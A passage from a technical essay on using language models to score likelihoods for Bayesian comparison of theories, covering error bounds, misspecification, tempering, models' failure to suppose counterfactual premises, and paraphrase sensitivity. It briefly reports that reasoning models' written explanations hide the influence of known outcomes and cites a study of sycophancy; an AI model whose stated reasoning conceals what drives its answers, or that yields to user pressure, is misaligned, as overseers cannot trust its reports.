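2. exp(−e) × P(D) ≤ P̂(D) ≤ exp(e) × P(D), because P(D) is a sum of likelihoods times priors and line 1 holds for each of them.
3. exp(−2e) × P(h | D) ≤ P̂(h | D) ≤ exp(2e) × P(h | D), because the posterior is likelihood times prior divided by P(D), and at worst the errors in the two point in opposite directions.

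Each posterior probability is within a factor of exp(2e) of the correct one, where e is the maximum total error in a hypothesis's log-likelihood. With 50 observations and an error of up to 0.1 nats on each, e is 5 and the factor is about 22,000. A hypothesis with a true posterior of one in a million could be computed as having 2.2 per cent, and one with a true posterior of 50 per cent could be computed as having 0.005 per cent.

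The same factor limits the change in a likelihood ratio. The number game has only four observations, so an error of 0.1 nats on each makes e equal to 0.4. The ratio of 4,800 for "powers of two" over "even numbers" could then be anywhere between about 2,200 and 10,700.

An error that all hypotheses share cancels, so the spread of the errors matters more than their size. If the scorer overstates every log-likelihood by between 4 and 5 nats, no posterior probability is off by more than a factor of exp(1), or about 2.7.

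Research on privacy uses the same bound for a different purpose. In *On the Theory and Practice of Privacy-Preserving Bayesian Data Analysis* (2016), Foulds, Geumlek and colleagues consider publishing one random draw from a posterior based on personal records. If replacing one person's record changes the log-likelihood by at most C, it changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most exp(2C). *Bayesian Differential Privacy through Posterior Sampling* (2013) contains an earlier form of the result.

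The bound is useless if a hypothesis can give an observation a probability of zero, because the log-likelihood can then be wrong by an infinite amount. For yes-or-no data, Foulds and colleagues avoid this by keeping the probability away from 0 and 1. If the limits are 0.05 and 0.95, one observation can change the log-likelihood by at most ln 19, or 2.9 nats. Predict-and-compare avoids the problem by allowing for noise, so a single wrong prediction can't eliminate a correct theory.

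The bound also requires the estimates to be accurate for the data that actually occurred, not just on average over possible data. Suppose a scorer has the correct distribution for "powers of two", except that it gives the exact sequence 16, 8, 2, 64 a probability of zero and spreads the missing probability over the other sequences. Its distribution differs from the correct one by less than 0.1 per cent in total, but if that sequence is observed, "powers of two" gets a posterior probability of zero even when it is the true rule. *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2019) uses this distinction to reconcile two sets of results: posteriors are stable when the log-likelihoods are close at the observed data, and "brittle" when only the distributions over possible data are close. A scorer's average accuracy on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on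 a particular dataset.

### Errors that average out and errors that add up

The factor of 22,000 applies only if all the errors for a given hypothesis have the same sign. If errors of 0.1 nats were independent, and positive as often as negative, they would mostly cancel. After 50 observations, the error in the log-likelihood ratio would have a standard deviation of 1 nat, which is a factor of 2.7 in the likelihood ratio.

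In general, independent noise grows with the square root of the number of observations, n, while a constant bias grows with n itself. Suppose that each observation truly favours theory A over theory B by 0.2 nats, and that the scorer adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 nat to each score. Comparing the theories takes two scores per observation, so after n observations the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of √(2n). A's true lead is 0.2n. The lead reaches two standard deviations when

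0.2n = 2√(2n), or n = 200.

The table also shows what happens if the scorer has a constant bias of 0.3 nats per observation in B's favour, assuming normally distributed noise.

| Observations | True lead of A (nats) | Standard deviation of the noise (nats) | Chance that A scores higher, no bias | Chance that A scores higher, with bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2 | 4.5 | 67% | 41% |
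| 50 | 10 | 10 | 84% | 31% |
| 200 | 40 | 20 | 98% | 16% |
| 2,000 | 400 | 63 | nearly 100% | under 0.1% |

Any constant bias above 0.2 nats in B's favour puts B ahead in the long run, and more data only increases confidence in the wrong answer. A bias below 0.2 nats leaves A ahead in the long run but misstates the strength of the evidence. For example, the verifier that wrongly accepted 5 per cent of non-members reduced the advantage of "powers of two" from 2.12 to 1.54 nats per number.

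Unbiased noise can also be misleading, because it enters Bayes' rule as if it were evidence. With equal priors, A probably has the higher posterior after 50 observations, but there is a 7 per cent chance that B's posterior is above 99 per cent.

If the noise in the model's scores is independent from call to call, averaging ten scores for each item reduces the number of observations needed from 200 to 20. But averaging doesn't reduce an error that is the same in every call. Such an error might come from the model's difficulty in setting aside what it learned in training, since every call uses the same weights, or from prompt wording that all the calls share. Token probabilities are normally the same each time a prompt is repeated, so averaging them doesn't help.

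In a forecasting example, Murphy ran one model five times on whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025, which it did not. Four of the runs did not account for the site's use of static map images, which are slow to update. The run that did gave a probability of 0.28, but the average of all five was 0.57. More runs would have brought the average closer to the model's typical forecast, which was wrong here. Murphy chose this question as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such shared mistakes are.

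### What Bayes' rule converges to

Statisticians call a set of hypotheses misspecified if none of them gives the distribution that produced the data. A scorer can cause misspecification even when the true theory is in the set, because Bayes' rule uses the distribution the scorer assigns to the theory.

The standard measure of how far such a distribution Q is from the true distribution P₀ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

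KL(P₀, Q) = Σₓ P₀(x) × ln[P₀(x) / Q(x)]

This is the average number of nats per observation that one loses by predicting with Q instead of P₀. Over a large number n of independent observations, the log-likelihood ratio between two hypotheses is therefore about n times the difference between their divergences, and it favors the hypothesis with the smaller divergence, whether or not that hypothesis is true.

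For instance, suppose the hidden rule is "even numbers" and the only rival is "any number from 1 to 100". The scorer gives the correct probabilities for the rival. For "even numbers", it puts 90 per cent of the probability on ten popular numbers, such as 2, 10 and 100, and spreads the rest over the other forty. Its distribution for "even numbers" then diverges from the true distribution by 1.36 nats, compared with 0.69 for "any number". After twenty examples, all of them even, the correct likelihood ratio is about a million to one for "even numbers", but the scorer's ratio is typically about 650,000 to one against it. A Scientist AI that relied on this scorer would be confident in the wrong rule even in this simple case, and its safety would depend partly on such posteriors.

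*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) shows that, under certain conditions, the posterior eventually concentrates on a particular set of parameter values. If the set contains more than one value, the posterior may keep shifting within it. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extends the theory to very large families of distributions. It proves that the posterior concentrates around the distribution with the smallest divergence from the true one if the prior gives enough probability to that distribution's neighbourhood and the family isn't too complex. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) uses examples to show why such assumptions are necessary.

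Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a regression that wrongly assumes normally distributed errors can still find the correct curve. The squared-error formula in predict-and-compare makes the same assumption, so it could rank numerical theories correctly even if the errors aren't normal. However, the posterior may have the wrong width. *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) gives the example of estimating a mean while assuming a standard deviation of 1. If the true standard deviation is 3, an interval with a posterior probability of 95 per cent contains the true mean only about 49 per cent of the time.

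The overconfidence is most extreme when the hypotheses are about equally wrong. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Yang and Zhu, 2018) considers a fair coin and two hypotheses, which put the chance of heads at 0.4 and 0.6. Both are equally wrong, so a posterior near one half would be reasonable. But after 1,000 tosses, only 27 per cent of datasets leave the posterior between 1 and 99 per cent, and after a million tosses, fewer than 1 per cent do. In the rest, one hypothesis has a posterior above 99 per cent, and chance determines which.

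If the first hypothesis is 0.42 instead of 0.4, it is closer to the truth, and its posterior approaches 1 as the number of tosses grows. But after 1,000 tosses, the worse hypothesis still gets a posterior above 99 per cent in 14.8 per cent of datasets, and that share stays above 1 per cent until there are more than 11,000 tosses. As Yang and Zhu put it, the method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable". This overconfidence doesn't occur when both hypotheses are wrong in the same direction, as 0.4 and 0.42 are.

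Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, found the same behaviour in published research. In a well-known comparison of nine models of the economy, one model had a posterior of 99 per cent. The researchers created 1,000 new datasets by resampling blocks of the original data. In 35 per cent of these datasets, some model had a posterior above 99 per cent, but five different models won at least once.

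In their analysis of regression models, the log-likelihood ratio varies more between datasets if the models make very different predictions, have a lot of flexibility that they don't share, or underestimate how variable the data are. Predict-and-compare underestimates this variability when it assumes an error rate of 5 per cent for hypotheses that are wrong at least 20 per cent of the time.

Resampling is also a useful check for language models. If the model has scored every item separately, we can resample the stored scores to see how often the winning theory changes, without calling the model again. But a constant bias affects every resample, so a theory that wins consistently may still be wrong.

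### Raising the likelihood to a power

A common remedy for overconfidence is to raise the likelihood to a power α below 1, which statisticians call tempering:

P_α(h | D) ∝ P(D | h)^α × P(h)

Raising the likelihood to a power α multiplies every log-likelihood by α. Holmes and Walker (2017), in *Assigning a value to a power likelihood in a general Bayesian model*, justify this by treating the negative log-likelihood as a measure of how badly a hypothesis fits, with α setting the weight of that measure relative to the prior. An α of 1 gives the ordinary Bayes' rule. The posterior understates the uncertainty if α is too high and overstates it if α is too low.

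Tempering reduces the bound on the effect of errors to exp(2αe). With e = 5 and α = 0.1, the bound falls from 22,000 to 2.7. But tempering also shrinks the genuine evidence, as does dividing a score by its number of tokens, so reaching the original level of confidence would take ten times as much data.

Tempering also doesn't change which hypothesis has the highest likelihood. In the example with a bias of 0.3 nats, setting α = 0.1 reduces B's expected lead after 2,000 observations from 200 nats to 20, but B is still ahead. A fixed power works best when the only problem is repetition. If every piece of evidence appears three times in the data, α = 1/3 corrects the posterior exactly.

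Theoretical results also suggest that tempering has limited benefits. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, report earlier work showing that in large samples, raising the likelihood to a fixed power changes the posterior's width but not its centre. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, prove that the choice of power hardly affects predictions once there is enough data for the posterior to concentrate. The posterior still concentrates on a wrong distribution, so its predictions remain miscalibrated. In small samples, tempering can improve predictions.

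Choosing the power α is difficult. Holmes and Walker choose α so that the expected information gain from an observation equals what it would be if the model were correct. In one of their examples, the counts vary much more than the model allows (a variance of 14.4 where the model implies 3.3), and their formula gives an α of about 0.68. Their method requires hypotheses that differ in a continuous numerical parameter, which a list of prose theories doesn't have. One could instead choose the α that predicts held-out data best, but this can be unstable. In simulations of a misspecified regression by Ray and colleagues, one such method chose values of α that shrank roughly in proportion to 1/n, so the total weight of the evidence stopped growing as more data arrived. Two other methods settled on a constant α.

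Experiments with language models have produced very low powers. In Murphy's forecasting test, where the power was called α, even the best version used only 0.35. The two versions that rated each full search result without reference to earlier evidence did best at 0.05, which nearly ignores the evidence.

*Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (2026) tested a system that updated its probabilities after each utterance in 150 negotiation dialogues. The probabilities got worse as evidence accumulated, as one would expect if errors add up. Limiting each utterance's score to between −3 and 3 nats changed nothing, because every score was already within that range. Raising the likelihoods to smaller powers, from 1 down to 1/100, steadily improved the Brier score, a measure of squared error, but only by pushing the probabilities towards equality. No setting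 did better than giving every possibility the same probability.

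## Whether the model can suppose what it has learned is false

To estimate a likelihood, a language model has to suppose that the hypothesis is true, even if the hypothesis contradicts what the model learned in training. If its estimates still depend partly on that training, those for an unorthodox theory will be biased towards the established view. Because this bias is constant, it adds up over observations.

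### How the received view leaks into the likelihood

One false theory says that force equals mass times velocity (F = mv), so things move only while something pushes them. Suppose someone pushes a puck across smooth ice and lets go, and this theory gives a probability of 0.9 to the puck stopping at once and 0.01 to it sliding on, while ordinary physics gives 0.01 and 0.9. Both leave 0.09 for other outcomes.

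One can picture the model's error as a mixture:

estimated p(x | h) = (1 − k) × p(x | h) + k × p(x | background)

Here the background is the received view, and k is the share of the answer that comes from that view. The formula is only an illustration, since real errors need not follow it. The table gives the likelihood ratio between F = mv and ordinary physics, assuming the model scores ordinary physics correctly.

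| What the puck does | Correct ratio | Ratio if k = 0.1 | Ratio if k = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stops at once | 90 to 1 for F = mv | 81 to 1 for | 45 to 1 for |
| Slides on | 90 to 1 against F = mv | 9 to 1 against | 2 to 1 against |

With k = 0.5, both outcomes get an estimate of 0.455. That halves the support for F = mv when the puck stops, but removes nearly all the evidence against it when the puck slides on. The same asymmetry holds for other values of k, so an unorthodox theory keeps most of the support it should have, while most of the evidence against it is lost. The estimate is never below (1 − k) × p(x | h), so support shrinks by a factor of at most 1/(1 − k). The estimate is also never below k × p(x | background), so no single observation can favour the received view by more than 1/k to 1.

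The mixture also makes unorthodox theories look alike. If one theory gives the sliding puck a probability of 0.01 and another gives it 0.3, the correct ratio is 30 to 1, but with k = 0.5 the estimated ratio is 1.3 to 1.

If the model reverts to ordinary physics for a whole list of observations at once, rather than mixing the two views for each observation separately, the limit of 1/k applies to the entire list. With k = 0.5, a thousand observations of sliding pucks would favor ordinary physics over F = mv by at most 2 to 1.

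### Altered rules and flipped labels

Early experiments tested whether models could follow a rule that differs from the usual one. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the rules of 11 tasks. For example, they asked models to add in base 9 instead of base 10, to predict the output of programs in a version of Python that counts list positions from 1, and to judge whether chess openings were legal after knights and bishops had swapped places. GPT-4 and three other models usually did better than chance under the new rules but consistently worse than under the old ones. In some cases, addition accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

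A model might fail because it misread the rule, so Wu and colleagues added simple comprehension checks, such as asking which number comes next in base 9. GPT-4 usually passed them and still did worse on the full task. So a model may restate a hypothesis correctly and still make predictions that don't follow from it.

All the models did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. This is probably because bases 8 and 16 are common in computing and so appear more often in training text. If k also depends on how often people have written about an alternative, it will be highest for a theory that nobody has written about. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap on addition problems, but the gains levelled off before the gap closed.

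Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, used examples to contradict what a model had learned. The prompt contained texts with the wrong labels, such as favourable film reviews marked "negative", and the model then labelled new texts. Wei and colleagues still counted the ordinary labels as correct, so a model that followed the examples should score far below 50 per cent. Small models hardly changed their answers, but the average accuracy of text-davinci-002, a large model of the time, fell from 90.3 to 22.5 per cent.

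These figures allow a rough estimate of k. If text-davinci-002 had followed the flipped labels as reliably as it followed the ordinary ones, it would have scored 9.7 per cent instead of 22.5. If the whole difference comes from reverting to the ordinary labels, k is (22.5 − 9.7) / (90.3 − 9.7), or 0.16. Even a k this low would reduce evidence of 90 to 1 against a theory to about 6 to 1.

Training models to follow instructions made them worse at adopting flipped labels. With every label flipped, the best of Google's PaLM models still gave the original label 31 per cent of the time, while the instruction-tuned versions never gave it less often than chance. A model can also choose the flipped label but give it too little probability, which accuracy doesn't measure. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that log-likelihoods, like accuracy,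 were usually significantly worse with flipped labels.

### Premises that contradict what the model knows

In these tests the new rule was arbitrary. A theory about the world is harder to suppose, because the model has to change some beliefs and keep the rest. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) gives the example "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" To answer, the model has to give up the fact that Paris is in France but keep the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Estimating a likelihood also requires the model to set aside only the beliefs that conflict with the theory.

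In one experiment, models were given a premise about a cause and asked whether one event causes another. When the premise agreed with common knowledge, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking were right at least 90 per cent of the time. When it added something new, such as that heavy rain makes a boy eat vegetables, accuracy was between 60 and 75 per cent. When it contradicted common knowledge, accuracy fell to about 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 160 examples raised accuracy to about 90 per cent for new information but barely improved it for contradictions.

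Yamin and colleagues describe two ways a model can fail. It can ignore the premise, as in the mixture, or it can follow the premise too far and drop knowledge it should have kept. The mixture leaves out the second failure, and that failure could make a theory look worse than it is.

Some of their questions are also open to dispute. In one, the premise is that excessive rain causes deserts to expand, and the question is whether excessive rain promotes the growth of cacti. The intended reasoning is that more desert means more cacti, but someone could reasonably answer that the rain would drown them. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) notes that such open-ended questions can be underspecified and have several plausible outcomes. Some of the measured errors may therefore come from different readings of the premise.

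Formal logic avoids this ambiguity. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues, 2025) gave 11 models arguments whose conclusions were true or false in the real world, and told them to reason only from the premises. Accuracy averaged 72 per cent when the logic agreed with common knowledge and 58 per cent when it conflicted. The gap didn't grow with the length of the argument. It was small for simple steps such as "if A then B; A; therefore B", but over 30 points for two forms of argument that involve negation. Refuting a theory takes this kind of step, since the reasoning is that the theory implies B, B did not happen, and therefore the theory is false.

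More recent models predict the direction of a change more reliably than its size. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro observations from worlds with different physics. Each model had to infer the rules, state them precisely and predict new cases, using a fresh session for each stage. The models passed 6 of 15 runs in a world where F = mv, 6 of 15 under Aristotle's mechanics, and none of 15 in a world with new laws in four domains. In the last world, they almost never got the direction of a change wrong, but they often computed the wrong ratio by reverting to standard physics.

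For a likelihood, a wrong ratio can matter as much as a wrong direction. If F = mv, an object pushed with constant force for twice as long travels twice as far. In ordinary physics, starting from rest, it travels four times as far. A judge who asks only whether the distance increases will find that the two theories agree. But if the model predicts four times the distance when asked to suppose F = mv, a squared-error formula will penalise F = mv for its rival's prediction.

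### Pretending not to know the result

Scoring a theory on published data requires a further kind of supposition, because the model may have learned the result in training. If it has, the background in the mixture gives the actual outcome a probability close to 1. Suppose two theories give that outcome probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01. The correct likelihood ratio is 90 to 1, but with k = 0.5 the mixture reduces it to about 1.9 to 1, even if neither theory is the received view.

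Forecasting research has directly tested whether a model can set aside a result it knows. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 477 questions from forecasting tournaments and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. Of the questions, 201 had resolved before any model's training data ended, and 276 resolved after every model's training data ended. If the instruction worked, the models should have done about equally well on both sets. It closed only 48 per cent of the performance gap between the sets on average, ranging from 91 per cent for business questions to 33 per cent for politics.

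The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell inside the training period of DeepSeek-V3.2 but after that of GPT-5.1. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a Brier score of 0.136 and GPT-5.1 had 0.204 (lower is better). On questions from after both training periods, GPT-5.1 did slightly better, with about 0.21 against 0.23.

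The three models trained for reasoning had a larger gap than the other six (0.097 against 0.067 when all of them reasoned step by step). Yet 98.8 per cent of their written reasoning did not mention later events. Known outcomes can evidently influence a forecast without appearing in the explanation, so reading the explanation is a poor way to detect that influence.

Using only data from after a model's stated cutoff date is safer, but the model may still have encountered the result. *OracleProto* (2026), a framework for testing forecasts, cites evidence that the effective cutoff varies between topics and sources.

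### A theory as an assumption or as a claim

The way a prompt presents information can also change how much a model relies on it. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) had models read the caption of a photograph and give the probability of a statement about the scene. A separate call added a sentence that strengthened or weakened the statement, introduced with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

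He tested 15 combinations of models and settings on 120 or 240 captions each. Sentences presented as fact moved the probability in the right direction by 16 to 29 points on average. Presenting the same sentences as hearsay reduced the movement by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 of the 15 combinations. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the movement fell from 25.3 to about 20 points.

Hearsay should count for less than fact, because the speaker could be wrong. The data don't show how much less, because they record only the direction in which each sentence should move the probability. Discounting alone should never reverse that direction, but reversals became more common in all seven combinations that Jhang ran locally or through coding tools. For GPT-6.1 Sol, they rose from 9.2 to 11.7 per cent. Random variation may explain part of this rise, because noise can more easily push an answer the wrong way when the average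 movement is smaller.

The discount was also uneven between strengthening and weakening sentences. For OLMo-2, a small open model, the hearsay wording cut the effect of strengthening sentences from 14.4 to 4.7 points but left the effect of weakening sentences at about 26. For GPT-6.1 Sol, it mainly reduced the effect of weakening sentences, from 24.7 to 16.5 points. An uneven discount wouldn't cancel out in a comparison of two hypotheses.

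Jhang changed the wording of the evidence, not of the hypothesis, and he measured posteriors. But there is a reason to expect a similar problem with hypotheses. Suppose a prompt begins "Some physicists claim that F = mv", and the model gives that claim a probability of c. A sensible prediction is then

c × p(x | h) + (1 − c) × p(x | h is false)

If ordinary physics is the only serious alternative, this is the mixture with k = 1 − c. For a theory to which the model assigns a probability of 1 per cent, k is 0.99. The model would be making a reasonable prediction given that some physicists make this claim, but the likelihood is the prediction given that the claim is true. The prompt should therefore tell the model to assume that the theory is true. Joishy and colleagues included an instruction of this kind in their prompts, and their results suggest that it won't be enough.

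### Why new science is the hardest case

A correct new theory often contradicts the literature the model was trained on. The mixture reduces such a theory's support only a little, because the observations that favour it are improbable under the received view. The theory's incorrect rivals pose a greater danger.

A new theory has to explain both an anomaly and the established results that the old theory already explained. Many theories can explain the anomaly, but most of them fail on the established results. Suppose a correct new theory and an incorrect one both give the anomaly a probability of 0.9, but the correct theory gives each of three established results a probability of 0.9 and the incorrect one gives each 0.01. The likelihood ratio should be 90³, or 729,000 to 1, in favor of the correct theory. With k = 0.5, the model fills in the established results for the incorrect theory, and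 the ratio falls to about 8 to 1. If all the theories start with equal priors, a search that produces dozens of incorrect theories like this one would leave most of the probability on them.

Models also have difficulty finding unfamiliar laws. *SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 20 classic scientific laws and on altered versions of them. After four observations, the models recovered the exact formula of the original laws in 18 to 67 per cent of attempts, but no model, including GPT-6 Astra, ever recovered that of an altered law. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the models' priors, which favour familiar laws. Alternatively, four observations may be too few to identify an unusual formula, whereas a familiar one is easy to guess.

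*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) had models explore simulated scenes, 14 of which had one altered law, without hinting that anything was different. Some models observed an anomaly but did not investigate it. So the observation that would favour a new theory may never be included in the likelihood calculation.

### What might reduce the leak

One remedy is to replace familiar terms such as "force" with invented ones, as ProteinWorld, a test described later, does. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, large models lost very little accuracy when the labels were "foo" and "bar" instead of "negative" and "positive". But Zhang described the observations in everyday language, without physics terms, and the models still reverted to standard ratios. The models may recognise a familiar situation from its structure. Invented terms also hide background knowledge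 that the theory leaves intact and that a scorer needs to predict anything beyond what the theory states.

Compiling the hypothesis into a program prevents the leak at the stage of prediction, because a program written for F = mv applies that law regardless of what the model has learned. A second setting of *SciGame* gives some indirect support for this approach. The model receives a formula containing both the original and the altered law, and must work out from four observations which one applies. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 98.3 per cent of attempts with the original laws and 96.7 per cent with the altered ones. Weaker models still tended towards the familiar law. GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate was 90 per cent with the original laws and 40 per cent with the altered ones, and DeepSeek-V4 Flash's was 92 and 48 per cent. The simulations contain no measurement noise, so they test whether a model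 can choose between two laws, not how accurately it estimates a likelihood ratio.

Translating a theory into a program is open to the same error, because a model may correct an unorthodox theory, such as one about "prime numbers, including 1", as it writes the code. Models had trouble both writing and running programs in the altered version of Python. A useful check is to run the finished program on a case where the theory and the accepted view disagree, such as the puck on the ice.

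Explicit reasoning has had mixed results. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, asking for step-by-step reasoning usually helped but did not close the gap. GPT-5 Thinking was still near chance on contradictory premises. Joishy and colleagues had more success by having the model judge whether a conclusion is believable before judging whether it follows. This cut the gap from 14 to 7 points and raised overall accuracy by 4 points. Asking a model to review its own work is less promising. In Zhang's study, the models' reviews wrongly reported no errors in at least two thirds of the runs that contained an earlier error.

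The last option is to subtract the background. If the mixture were exactly right, one could ask the model for its prediction without the hypothesis and solve for the likelihood:

p(x | h) = [estimated p(x | h) − k × p(x | background)] / (1 − k)

For the sliding puck, this gives (0.455 − 0.5 × 0.9) / 0.5, or 0.01, the correct value. But an estimate of 0.45 for k gives 0.09, which makes the evidence against F = mv 10 to 1 instead of 90 to 1, and an estimate of 0.51 gives a negative result. The correction is much more stable when the puck stops, where a k of 0.45 still gives 82 to 1, but in that case the error did little harm even without the correction. Subtracting the logarithm of the background score doesn't help either, because that term cancels from the likelihood ratio, like the earlier correction for common phrases.

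Some decoding methods adjust how much weight a model gives to its prompt relative to its stored knowledge. Yamin and colleagues mention two, AdaCAD and CD2, but note that such methods are generally not designed for counterfactual reasoning, which requires the model to disregard some of its stored knowledge and use the rest.

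## Sensitivity to paraphrase and prompt format

In Jhang's experiment, the effect of a piece of evidence depended on how the prompt introduced it. A model's estimate can also depend on how the prompt words the hypothesis. It shouldn't, because a likelihood belongs to what a hypothesis means. If the wordings w₁ and w₂ mean the same, then

P(D | w₁) = P(D | w₂)

Paraphrase invariance requires a language model to assign the same probability to the data when a theory is paraphrased. It does not require the paraphrases themselves to be equally probable, and *Apples to Apples?* (2026) argues that there is no theoretical reason to expect two paraphrases to have similar probabilities as strings.

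### When two wordings mean the same

"Even numbers" and "numbers divisible by two" are paraphrases because any observation that fits one fits the other. It is harder to say whether "most of the numbers are even" and "more than half of the numbers are even" are paraphrases. Logically, both are true if 51 per cent of the numbers are even, but "most" often suggests a clear majority. Suppose "more than half" makes every share from 50 to 100 per cent equally probable, while "most" makes every share from 70 to 100 per cent equally probable. If 11 of 20 numbers are even, the likelihood is about six times higher under "more than half". So if a scorer gives the two sentences different likelihoods, the difference may be correct.

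Tests of prompt sensitivity usually apply a looser standard. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, count a change to a question as harmless if it preserves the correct answer and everything needed to find it. By their checks, 99.8 per cent of the altered questions kept all the crucial information. Replacing "most" with "more than half" could pass this test and still change the hypothesis. Paraphrases written by a model can also stray further from the original meaning than they appear to. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, point out that two sentences can share nearly all their words but differ in meaning because two terms are swapped.

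### Spread and gap

A wording effect of 1 nat is harmless if one theory leads by 50 nats, and serious if it leads by 1. A useful measure is therefore

R = spread / gap

where the spread is the standard deviation of the log-likelihood across wordings of one hypothesis, and the gap is the difference between the average log-likelihoods of the two rivals.

Suppose the program in the number game accepts 8, 16, 24 and 64, and the hypotheses are "multiples of four" and "multiples of two". The exact log-likelihoods are −12.9 and −15.6, so the data are 16 times as likely under "multiples of four". The table gives invented scores for four wordings of each hypothesis.

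| Wording | Four | Two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "multiples of …" | −11.5 | −13.0 |
| "numbers divisible by …" | −12.5 | −14.5 |
| "numbers of the form 4n" or "2n" | −13.5 | −16.0 |
| "numbers that leave no remainder on division by …" | −16.5 | −18.5 |
| Average | −13.5 | −15.5 |

The spread is about 2.2 nats for each hypothesis and the gap is 2.0, so R is about 1.1. If one rule is worded as "multiples of two" and the other as "numbers that leave no remainder on division by four", the wrong hypothesis scores 3.5 nats higher, a likelihood ratio of 33 to 1. Four of the 16 possible pairings of wordings reverse the ranking. If scores are normally distributed and each hypothesis is given one random wording, the chance of a reversal is 24 per cent at R = 1, 8 per cent at R = 0.5 and 0.2 per cent at R = 0.25.

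The standard deviation of scores across wordings is a better measure of sensitivity than the difference between the highest and lowest scores, because that difference grows as one tries more wordings. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) similarly found that the number of distinct answers models gave to a question grew with the number of paraphrases they received.

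More data reduces R only up to a point. Suppose a wording shifts the score of every observation by the same amount, with standard deviation a across wordings, and adds a separate shift for each observation, with standard deviation b. If the gap is g nats per observation, then after n observations

R = √(a² + b²/n) / g

With a = 0.1, b = 0.5 and g = 0.2, R is 2.5 after one observation and 0.7 after 25, and never falls below 0.5. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found that both kinds of shift affect accuracy. On average, the interaction between phrasing and example accounted for 54 per cent of the variability per example, and a single phrasing was rarely the best or worst across all examples.

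*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of sycophancy, the tendency of models to give in to a user's pressure, reports a ratio similar to 1/R. The standard deviation between wordings of the same type of pressure was 0.45 on the log-odds scale, and the standard deviation between types was 2.1 times as large. Wording therefore made the differences between types less clear but did not change their order much.

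### From formatting effects to scoring effects

Early experiments found that formatting alone had large effects on accuracy. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested models on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, sampling ten formats for each that differed only in details such as capitalization, spacing and field separators. The median difference in accuracy between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. The format also affected which model scored higher. When either the 13- or the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 led by at least 2 points in one format, the other led by at least 2 points in a different format 14 per cent of the time.

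Sclar and colleagues mostly marked a model correct when it gave the right answer the highest probability among the valid options. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that this kind of scoring causes much of the measured sensitivity. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. For multiple-choice questions, they compared log-likelihood scoring with having the model write an answer and Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether it matched the correct one.

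Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, ranged from 25 to 90 per cent under log-likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points, compared with 0.5 points under the judge. The average rank correlation between templates for the four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92 with the judge. On a mathematics benchmark, where a program could recognise equivalent expressions, rigid scoring was already about as stable as the judge.

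Average accuracy can stay stable even when individual answers change. In a sample checked by people, the answers were either all right or all wrong across the 12 templates for 86 per cent of the ARC-Challenge questions, but for only 52 per cent of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a harder science test. Hua and colleagues' claim is therefore convincing for average accuracy but weaker for particular questions.

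### Consequences for each way of scoring

The result is a problem for token scoring. Someone testing whether a model can answer science questions can dismiss unstable log-likelihoods as an artifact of the test, but token scoring uses them as P(D | h) in Bayes' rule.

Predict-and-compare should benefit if the program that compares answers accepts equivalent forms. It still depends on the predictions being stable, which is less certain for numbers. *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026) tested models on calculating conditions in electrical networks. Changing from a narrative prompt to another format raised the mean absolute error of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 0.257 to 0.445 and lowered that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0.772 to 0.672. If all of Gemini's errors were of average size, the format change alone would lower a hypothesis's log-likelihood by a further 6.6 nats over 100 observations,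 using the squared-error formula with τ = 1.

When a hypothesis is compiled into a program, its wording can matter only during translation. If "multiples of four" and "numbers divisible by four" produce programs that accept the same numbers, the spread is zero. If the programs accept different numbers, the earlier check of comparing those numbers will show where they differ.

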